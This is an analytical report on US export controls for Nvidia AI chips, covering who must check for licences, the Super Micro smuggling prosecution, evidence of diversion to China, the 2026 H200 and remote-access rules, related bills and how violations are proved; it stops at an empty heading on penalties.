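Most of Megaspeed's servers came from the server maker Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia. Every company in a supply chain like this has to follow the export rules, but usually only one has to work out whether a given shipment needs a licence.

### Who has to check for a licence

For goods leaving the United States, that company is the exporter. BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* normally gives this role to the "U.S. principal party in interest". EXIM, the US government's export credit agency, explains the term as the party in the United States that gets the primary benefit from the export, usually the seller. In 2000 BXA, which later became BIS, amended the rules so that every transaction would have a party clearly responsible for the licence. An exporter can delegate the paperwork to a freight forwarder,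 but that does not by itself relieve it of responsibility. The main exception is a "routed" sale, in which the foreign buyer arranges the shipping and can agree in writing to take over the licence decision.

Once the goods are abroad, anyone who sends them on has to make the same check. The table shows the path of one batch of chips from Nvidia to Shenzhen.

| Step | Type of transaction | Who must check for a licence |
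|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in California | Domestic sale | Nobody |
| The server maker ships servers to a reseller in Singapore | Export | The server maker |
| The reseller sells them to a cloud provider in Singapore | Transfer within a country | The reseller |
| The cloud provider sends them to Shenzhen | Reexport | The cloud provider |

If neither Singapore firm had a Chinese parent or headquarters, only the shipment to Shenzhen needed a licence in 2024. The first row also shows how Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips even though its parent, Inspur, is on the Entity List. A sale inside the United States is not an export. But many chips never enter California. If Nvidia sends them from Taiwan to a server plant elsewhere in Asia, it has to check the rules for that country and for the server maker's ownership.

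### When a supplier further up is liable

A company can break the export rules without exporting anything. Part 764 of the EAR forbids anyone to cause, aid, induce, permit or approve an act that the regulations prohibit, or to conspire to commit one. Congress put similar bans in ECRA itself. Its ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of a violation (*50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*) covers goods "exported or to be exported", so it can apply to a sale between two companies in California.

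Suppose an Nvidia sales manager reads an email in which a reseller promises servers to a customer in Shenzhen, and Nvidia then sells the server maker 800 chips for those servers. Nvidia has sold goods knowing that a violation is about to occur, even though it has exported nothing itself. If the manager also advises the reseller to split the order among three shell companies, that is aiding the violation. But if nobody at Nvidia had any sign of the plan, the company would not be liable merely because it designed the chips.

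Honest mistakes are harder to judge because the ban on causing a violation does not mention knowledge. Suppose a server maker asks Nvidia whether a Singapore customer has a Chinese parent. Nvidia wrongly says no, and the server maker relies on that answer and ships without the licence it needed. BIS could argue that Nvidia caused the violation. Something like this could have happened with Megaspeed. Nvidia had made it a Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as "a public stamp of approval", so a server maker might have assumed that Nvidia had already looked into the company's ownership. The server maker would still have been responsible for its own shipments, and BIS has not publicly accused Nvidia of causing any violation.

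A case against a supplier would more likely rest on what the supplier knew. GW Thompson Law points out that BIS brought a knowledge-based charge even against Unisol, the camera seller, which had exported the goods itself. Such a charge would often be the most natural one against a company that sold only the components.

### *United States v. Liaw*

The largest American prosecution over Nvidia chips began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without licences. They also charged Steven Chang, who managed sales in Super Micro's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor they called a "fixer".

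The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers in that company's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to customers in China. To get Super Micro to approve the orders, the buyer and the defendants allegedly gave it false papers naming the buyer as the end user.

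Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1" and say it bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specifically allege that at least $510 million worth was diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often give the $2.5 billion total as the amount smuggled. At about $34,000 each, the average price of Megaspeed's chips, $510 million would buy about 15,000 chips. Some of the alleged shipments took place in the same month that Huang told reporters there was no evidence of diversion.

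Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to hide the missing machines before Super Micro's compliance staff conducted an audit in August 2025. Sun helped set up the dummy servers again that December and lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

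Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. He did so under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave November 2 as Liaw's trial date. The court then moved the trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

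The indictment charges only the three men, not Super Micro or Nvidia. Some of the confusion about this comes from Jay Clayton, who announced the charges as US attorney and later became director of national intelligence. In November he told CNN that his office had "indicted a company", and *All the Claims from Jensen Huang and Nvidia That Don’t Add Up* (Geraghty, 2026) then identified that company as Super Micro.

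Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who has left the board. If prosecutors prove their case, BIS could still try to attribute his knowledge to the company. In Super Micro's favour, prosecutors say the defendants deceived its compliance staff.

Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over a similar alleged scheme to export AI servers (Prior, 2026, *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides*). Super Micro had said in July that it was cooperating with the investigation and was not a target, and that any misconduct was the work of individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro*).

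The Liaw case supports Nvidia's argument that chips can be diverted from a long supply chain. The paperwork named a false end user, and the alleged organisers included a director of Super Micro, Nvidia's own customer. If Super Micro's compliance staff could not detect this, Nvidia was less likely to, because it was one step further from the end user.

The size of the orders was harder to disguise. Grunewald cites a report identifying the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and estimates that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. A rough calculation supports this, since $2.5 billion at $34,000 a chip buys about 74,000 chips, or 9,200 eight-chip servers, which would draw about 92 megawatts before cooling. Even a customer willing to forge a letter about one warehouse can't easily explain why a little-known company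 needs so much of Thailand's capacity. Super Micro was best placed to ask, because it had the orders. Nvidia would have needed to know that so many of the chips it sold to Super Micro were for one buyer, and nobody has shown that it did.

### Singapore's case over Dell and Super Micro servers

In early 2025 police in Singapore arrested several people accused of misleading suppliers of AI servers about the servers' end users. The servers, made by Dell and Super Micro, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. That March the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the authorities were investigating whether the servers contained Nvidia chips barred from China and whether they had left Malaysia for another country (Bloomberg, quoted in Geraghty).

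A buyer who lied to Dell about the end user may have committed fraud in Singapore even if every server is still in Malaysia. Under US export rules, whether anyone needed a licence would depend on where the servers went and who owns the end user. A fraud conviction in Singapore would therefore not by itself prove a violation of US export law. It would suggest that the server makers were deceived, unless their staff had ignored signs of the lie.

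One defendant in Singapore had a closer link to Nvidia. Grunewald reports that the chief executive of Aperia, one of the first Cloud Partners Nvidia approved in Southeast Asia, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, Nvidia's approval failed to keep out a smuggler, but that does not show that Nvidia knew about the smuggling.

### Evidence that chips reached China

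Sun's plea is an admission by a participant in a smuggling scheme. Most of the other evidence comes from buyers' records, computer networks and trade statistics, and none of these alone can show how a chip reached its user.

CNN found at least six Chinese universities on the US blacklist that said they had bought restricted Nvidia chips. At least three belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group with close ties to China's military. *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* (Tian, 2026) summarises similar purchases that Reuters found in procurement records. Northwestern Polytechnical University recorded buying two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026, and its cybersecurity school had contracted in January for access to two servers with eight H200s each. In a July 2025 procurement notice, Harbin Institute of Technology described a Super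 Micro machine with eight A100s, an older chip.

A university has little reason to invent a purchase, so these records are good evidence that it had, or was about to get, the chips. But they cover only 26 chips, which may not have entered China illegally. Chinese companies could buy A100s without a licence until 2022, and approved customers have been able to buy H200s under licence in 2026. Even if the chips entered legally, a Chinese supplier would ordinarily have needed an American licence to supply them to a university on the Entity List. Somebody in the supply chain probably broke the rules, but it may have been a Chinese reseller several sales removed from Nvidia. Tian goes too far in treating such records as proof "beyond dispute" that the chips were smuggled into China.

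In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, enough for four servers, in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava could not say where the chips were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The finding does not prove that they were in China, because a computer in another country can use a Chinese company's network. But if China Telecom owned the chips, the supplier would have needed a licence wherever they were.

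The much-repeated figure of 1.5 million smuggled chips began as an estimate of electrical power. In November 2026 Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that "more than 1.5GW" of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The next day Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* said this could be equivalent to up to 1.5 million chips. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the conversion allows one kilowatt for each chip:

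number of chips = total power ÷ power per chip

An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips. If the chips were newer and each drew 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the number would fall to 750,000. The number would rise if the 1.5 gigawatts counted only the power drawn by the chips themselves.

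SemiAnalysis derived the estimate from its own model of where AI chips are made and where they go, which it sells to subscribers. Some supporting evidence is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares customs records and finds that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Most countries' trade figures disagree somewhat, and in this case Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's.

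The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely. SemiAnalysis argues that many of the servers in the category must be AI machines because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far above the price of an ordinary server. The firm estimates this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

This is the best public evidence of large-scale smuggling. Importing the servers need not break Chinese law, so a Chinese buyer can declare them honestly even if a smuggler in Malaysia hid them. But customs officers record prices and categories, not whether BIS issued a licence. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. Some of these could be licensed H200s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. The public figures therefore suggest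 a large unlawful trade, but one well short of the estimated 1.5 million chips. The rest of that estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and data that outsiders cannot check.

Estimates for Alice Huang's dealings are even less certain. According to Grunewald, two people who know her told The Information that she had helped arrange for about 240,000 banned chips to be moved into China. Grunewald could not tell how many of these Megaspeed had bought. Grunewald also reports that Nvidia at first failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

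### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A Chinese company that uses an Nvidia chip may have bought it under licence, rented it lawfully in another country, or got it from a smuggler. The SemiAnalysis estimate excludes chips rented abroad, while Grunewald's figure of almost half of China's AI computing power includes them.

Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia helps Chinese AI companies get more out of its chips and knows that they use its Blackwell chips. This alone does not show that Nvidia knew of illegal exports, because it could have believed that the companies were renting the chips lawfully abroad. Proof that Nvidia's engineers had learned that the machines they were helping with were in China would be much stronger evidence.

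Renting Nvidia servers is no defence if the servers should not be in China. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers there. Grunewald reports that their owner, a drone distributor, bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, somebody supplied the servers unlawfully before Moonshot rented them.

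A company that rents chips can also have some control over the company that owns them. Alibaba rented chips from Megaspeed and reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. A loan alone does not make the lender a parent company, but if the terms let Alibaba choose Megaspeed's directors or take the servers whenever it liked, BIS could ask whether Megaspeed was really independent. A server maker or Nvidia would have needed to see the loan agreement to judge.

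### What Nvidia could control

Nvidia responded to the China Telecom report by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is obviously true of 32 chips and may be true of all smuggled chips as a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but the export controls are meant to limit China's supply. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 gigawatts, even the lower count of 750,000 chips is almost 20 times the number of H200s that Grunewald thinks China has received under licence.

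Huang's other reply, that no company can stop smuggling alone, is more persuasive. Nvidia could not have searched Company-1's unmarked boxes, and it has no power to arrest brokers or inspect ports. But it decides which companies become Cloud Partners and how many chips each server maker gets. It can also ask server makers to name the final customer for a large order, and warn them about customers it no longer trusts.

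Nvidia evidently has a way to reach the server makers. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro then reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. This suggests that Nvidia could easily have warned server makers about one customer. The episode doesn't show whether they would always obey Nvidia, because the new licence requirement gave them their own reason to stop these shipments.

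Surprisingly, Nvidia may not have told its server makers about a sales block. Teter indicated this to House members, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but it is not entirely clear from the committee's summary whether he meant the block on Megaspeed. The summary mentions his October 2025 order against Megaspeed, then a block since November on companies linked to Alice Huang, and then the possible failure to pass on "the sales block". He may have meant only the later one.

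If Teter meant the Megaspeed block, Nvidia had stopped its own sales but left the customer's main source of supply open. A server maker that didn't know about the block could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders with chips it bought from Nvidia. This might explain some of the shipments that arrived after the block.

No general rule required Nvidia to circulate its block list. But General Prohibition Ten would bar Nvidia from selling particular chips to a server maker if it knew the chips were for Megaspeed and was aware of a high probability that Megaspeed would divert them. Order records and emails between Nvidia and Aivres could show whether Nvidia had that knowledge.

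A server maker that Nvidia had warned about the unopened boxes would also have taken a serious legal risk by shipping more, because BIS treated a notice from another company as proof of knowledge in the Unisol case.

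## Rules that spell out customer checks: H200 sales and rented computing

Under BIS's general guidance, a seller decides how much to ask a customer that raises no suspicion. In 2026 BIS issued two rules that leave less to the seller's judgement. The January rule requires a company that wants to sell H200s to China to give BIS information about the buyer and the buyer's own users. Under the November rule, a sale can need a licence because of who will rent the chips.

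### Which chips China can buy

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to send these chips to China. It now considers an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between a processor and its memory, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a large language model. The table compares the makers' published figures with both limits.

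| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the MI325X's specifications. President Trump named that chip along with the H200 when he announced the policy in December 2025, according to JD Supra.

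The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still starts from a presumption that it will refuse a licence if a reseller wants to send H200s from Singapore to China, or if a Chinese company wants them for a subsidiary in Singapore. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the government test them and collect its 25% share.

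### What the seller must certify

An application that lacks the required certifications goes back to the presumption of refusal. Some of these certifications protect American buyers. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American orders. It must also show that China will receive no more than half as much of the product, measured by total TPP, as American customers have received since its launch. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

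An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the seller or the buyer, and it does not check the customer.

The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes, that no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the sale, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to BIS, along with an account of the physical security at the site. It must also list the intended remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is located in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

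Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 8,000 H200s and has three prospective tenants: a bank, a games studio and a university on the Entity List. The seller includes the bank and the studio on the customer list it gives BIS, but the cloud company has to turn the university away. If the studio then trains a model and wants to give its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to a partner not on the customer list, the studio needs BIS's permission.

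Another condition forbids a buyer that rents out the chips to "directly or indirectly" give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on them. If the studio used its model in a public chatbot, an army officer could open an account under a private name. Read literally, the condition would require the studio to keep him out, which would be very hard because few consumer services check their users that closely.

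These duties apply even if there are no red flags, unlike the duty to inquire in the general guidance. A false statement to BIS in a licence application can itself be a violation.

The rule requires the buyer to describe how it screens tenants, but sets no minimum standard for that screening, such as proof of who owns each tenant. Most of the information comes from the buyer, which has an interest in getting the sale approved. The seller does not have to certify that it will count the chips after delivery, although BIS can add that condition to a particular licence. BIS says it will routinely confirm what sellers certify, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

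### Teter and the Chinese companies' edits

Around early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Tim Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. He combined the edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, joined a call between US government agencies to present it. This account comes from a summary of Teter's testimony by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

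The committee said in its headline that "Chinese Military Companies" had helped write the conditions. Its objection is understandable, because the conditions were supposed to restrict what these companies could do with American chips, which gave them good reason to want weaker ones. Nvidia, which relayed the message, would earn more if the sales went through. The American public had no comparable opportunity to influence the conditions, because BIS issued the January rule without first publishing a draft for comment.

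Teter's account gives Nvidia a reasonable defence. He was helping Kessler, who had sent him the draft and asked him to join the call. Consulting the buyers also had a practical purpose, because a seller cannot certify who a Chinese cloud company's tenants are unless that company agrees to name them, and conditions that no buyer will accept produce neither sales nor information. It is less clear whether Kessler asked Teter to show the draft to the Chinese companies or that was Teter's idea.

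Kessler had defended the policy when BIS announced the January rule, saying that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The edits matter because his argument depends on how strict those conditions are.

"Helped write" is a stronger claim than the testimony supports, because edits can be sent without being accepted. Asking BIS to keep tenants' names confidential would be ordinary business, but an edit removing the limits on remote access by military users would be a serious concession if the government accepted it. The timing is also uncertain. BIS filed the rule for publication on January 13, so a draft that circulated in "early 2026" may have contained the terms of individual licences rather than the rule itself.

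The Pentagon keeps a list of what it considers Chinese military companies, and it added Tencent in January 2025. BIS does not necessarily treat a company on that list as a "military end user", the separate category used in the H200 rule. If BIS did consider a listed company a military end user, the seller could not make the required certification.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as facilitators for H200 sales. When House members raised reports that these firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does under the January rule, because a licensed buyer in Shanghai could pass its H200s to a military laboratory in the same city, the kind of user the certifications are meant to exclude. Teter may have meant something narrower, perhaps that smuggling into China was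 more urgent. But a company that treats China as a single destination has little reason to check the buyer's tenants or resellers.

A bill from Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, would give Congress a say in these licences by letting it review and block sales of advanced chips to China. The committee approved the bill, called the AI OVERWATCH Act, in January 2026, the week after the H200 rule took effect.

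### What a Chinese company could rent before November 2026

For most of the period in which Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, BIS did not treat renting out chips located abroad as an export. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them abroad.

BIS took a similar view of software. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that a company could let foreigners use software on its American servers without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Even a company on the Entity List could generally rent computing power, because a listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology.

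The data centre's ownership still mattered because of the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers. A Chinese company could rent from a Singaporean-owned data centre in Singapore, but its subsidiary there could not buy the same servers without a licence. Suppliers also had to watch for customers training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may now take a stricter view of some of those older rentals. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. For example, BIS writes that a licence was already required to supply these chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Read broadly, "for" could include chips that a data centre bought on behalf of a Chinese tenant. That would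 matter to anyone who supplied Megaspeed knowing that Alibaba would use the servers. But BIS had told the industry for years that renting was outside its rules, and a supplier that relied on this advice would have a good defence.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced in a press release that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS still has to interpret and enforce the rule and decide on the licences.

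The rule mainly controls the supply of chips to the data centre, and does not turn every rental into an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and from Macau. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

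The limit is a total TPP of 12,000,000. Dividing this by the score of one chip gives the number of chips a data centre can rent out before it needs a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

For the B200, which scores about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. Either limit is small compared with Megaspeed's imports, since 758 chips would be just over half a percent of them.

Still, 750 chips are enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as the H100. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips. The leading models of 2026 generally need far more computing than V3 did.

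BIS tried to stop operators from splitting a rental between sites to avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked data centers" count together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear how to count several Chinese tenants. If two unrelated companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, each is well below the limit, but their combined TPP is about 12.7 million. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for Chinese "companies". A cautious operator would add the tenants' computing power together until BIS clarifies this.

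The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents Chinese customers more computing than the limit allows, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export. BIS can regulate this change because, under the EAR, a change of end use or end user within a foreign country is a transfer. Data centres that were already renting above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

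BIS left out "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which videos appear in a social media feed. The exception exempts many ordinary uses by companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but it makes checking harder because the same servers can run recommendations during the day and train a language model at night. An operator relying on the exception must know what its customers are doing as well as who they are, but cloud providers often promise not to inspect what their customers run.

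Data centres in the United States appear to be outside the new control, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore need no licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Texas, but would need one to rent them in Japan.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work, gives a figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The remote-access limit may not account for all of it, since on the same day BIS also began requiring licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them abroad. This would fit the rule's design, because training a large model usually takes many chips working as one system, while a company can run a finished model at separate, smaller sites that each stay below the limit.

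### One rental in Osaka

Suppose a Shanghai company with no military ties wants to rent 1,000 H100s for six months from a Japanese-owned data centre in Osaka to train a customer-service language model. Japan is not one of the countries for which BIS requires a licence for every local buyer.

In October 2026 the supplier could ship the servers to Osaka without a licence, and the data centre could rent them to the Shanghai company without asking BIS, even if the supplier knew about the tenant.

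The same rental now has a TPP of 15.8 million, above the limit. The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the plan when it ships new servers. If the servers are already in Osaka, the data centre needs a licence before it hands them over to this tenant. If the rental began before the rule appeared, the data centre has until February 17 to obtain a licence or reduce the rental.

The table shows how changes to the arrangement would affect the answer, assuming that the data centre has no other Chinese tenants.

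| What the Shanghai company rents | Licence needed in October 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s to train a language model | No | Yes |
| 750 H100s for the same purpose | No | No |
| 500 in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo, run as one system | No | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s for an online shop's recommendations | No | No |

The supplier's position depends on what it knows. If the data centre names only a Japanese reseller of computing power as its tenant, and the reseller secretly serves the Shanghai company, an honest supplier may have no knowledge of the prohibited use. But a supplier that never asked who the reseller's customers were would struggle to show that it had done the robust due diligence BIS now requires. The supplier should ask for the largest tenants' names and ultimate parents, how many chips each will use, and what they will use them for. The data centre should promise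 to report any change.

Nvidia may be further from the tenant than the server maker that ships to Osaka. Even with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia will need the data centre's records to find out who is using the servers.

### Bills on location and customer checks

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location before export, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. Neither of the 2026 rules requires this. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. This reporting duty would be a large change, since sellers generally do not have to report diversion now.

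Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same month. Supporters argue that BIS has too few inspectors to visit every data centre, and that inspectors could use location reports to decide where to look. Congress had not yet made location checks compulsory when Nvidia announced its own requirement for foreign cloud providers in November 2026.

Nvidia has objected to building controls into chips mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over alleged back doors in the H20, so the worry about trust had some basis. But a location check can work without a way to turn the chip off. Nvidia has also decided to make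 Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many customers, which makes it hard to argue that such checks are impractical. Its objection is stronger against a law that requires a particular hardware design, because a flaw in hardware is hard to fix after the chips have shipped.

The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with rented computing, would amend ECRA to give Commerce explicit power to control remote access to American technology by certain foreign users. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Supporters say it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. The commercial objection is that foreign customers could move to providers that use no American chips, so American companies would lose the business and the government could no longer monitor it.

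The November rule reduces the need for this bill but does not remove it. BIS regulated rentals through the chips' export or transfer, so a court could still have to decide how far the agency's existing powers go. An explicit power over remote access would settle much of that argument and could also reach data centres in the United States. Commerce would still have to specify which documents a cloud provider must collect from a tenant.

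Congress has also considered chip controls in the annual defence bill, which attracts such proposals because it nearly always passes. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version, which would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Supporters, including Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, said that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait behind Chinese buyers. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the measure would restrict competition. Congress dropped it from the final bill that December. A month later BIS included a similar requirement in the H200 rule, under which sellers must certify that exports to China will not delay any American order.

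## Proving a breach and setting the penalty

BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed sale made by mistake, but prosecutors have to show that somebody meant to break the law. As of early December 2026, neither had announced a case against Nvidia.

### From honest mistake to crime

Suppose that in March 2025 a server maker sold $100 million worth of H100 servers without a licence to a Singapore firm whose parent company was in Shanghai. BIS could bring a civil case without showing that the seller knew about the parent. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* covers any conduct that the export regulations prohibit, and since that January the licence rule for these chips had applied regardless of what the seller knew. BIS would have to prove what the seller shipped, who owned the buyer, and that nobody had obtained a licence. If the buyer had forged its ownership papers, BIS might reduce the penalty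 or drop the case, but the sale would still have been unlawful.

If the sale took place in March 2024, BIS would also have to prove that the seller knew about the parent, or was aware of a high probability that one existed. In either year, BIS would generally need to prove knowledge if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the only problem was that it later sent the servers to Shenzhen.

In a contested civil case, BIS has to convince an administrative law judge that its account is more likely than not true. This standard of proof is separate from the "high probability" in the definition of knowledge. Suppose an email made the Shanghai parent obvious, and the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the sales manager read it. BIS wins, because he probably knew. If he certainly read the email, but it suggested only a 30 percent chance of a Chinese parent, BIS loses, because 30 percent is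 not a high probability.

Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted "willfully". Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Nvidia could hardly claim not to know the rules, since Huang told the Senate that a global team works on export compliance every day. Prosecutors would have more trouble showing what the company knew about Megaspeed.

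### Wilful blindness and a company's knowledge

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. A sales director meets both conditions if she thinks a buyer is probably Chinese-owned and cancels the ownership check to avoid confirming it, but meets neither if she is too busy to read the ownership report.

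Knowledge is easier for BIS to prove under the EAR, because awareness of a high probability already counts as knowledge. The sales director had knowledge before he cancelled the check, and cancelling it only gave BIS better evidence.

A company can generally be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee broke company policy. It is harder to say what a company knew when no single employee knew enough. Suppose a salesperson has heard that a customer's owner lives in Shanghai, an accountant has noticed that a Chinese company is paying the bills, and an engineer has failed to find some of the servers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to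 establish a guilty state of mind. If the three employees never spoke to each other, BIS could argue that the company had all the facts, but it would struggle to show that anyone was aware of what they implied. Its case would be much stronger if managers had deliberately kept the three from sharing what they knew.

This could matter for Nvidia because it is unclear who was responsible for putting the facts together. Huang testified that Teter was in charge of compliance. According to Paoletto, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Teter had denied this and described a group of about 52 people. Meeks concluded that "there was no one really in charge". If he is right, warnings about Megaspeed may have reached several people without anyone considering them together. That would be poor management, but it could make knowledge harder to prove.

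Such disorder would help Nvidia less once BIS came to set a penalty. In its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, BIS asks whether senior managers were unaware of a violation because they had disregarded their own responsibilities, and whether the company "should reasonably have known" what was happening. Geraghty asked whether anyone at Nvidia "knew (or should have known)" where the chips were going. A company that merely should have known has not violated the rules that depend on knowledge. But if it has violated the stricter rules, the fact that it should have known can increase the fine.

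### The penalty for a $100 million sale

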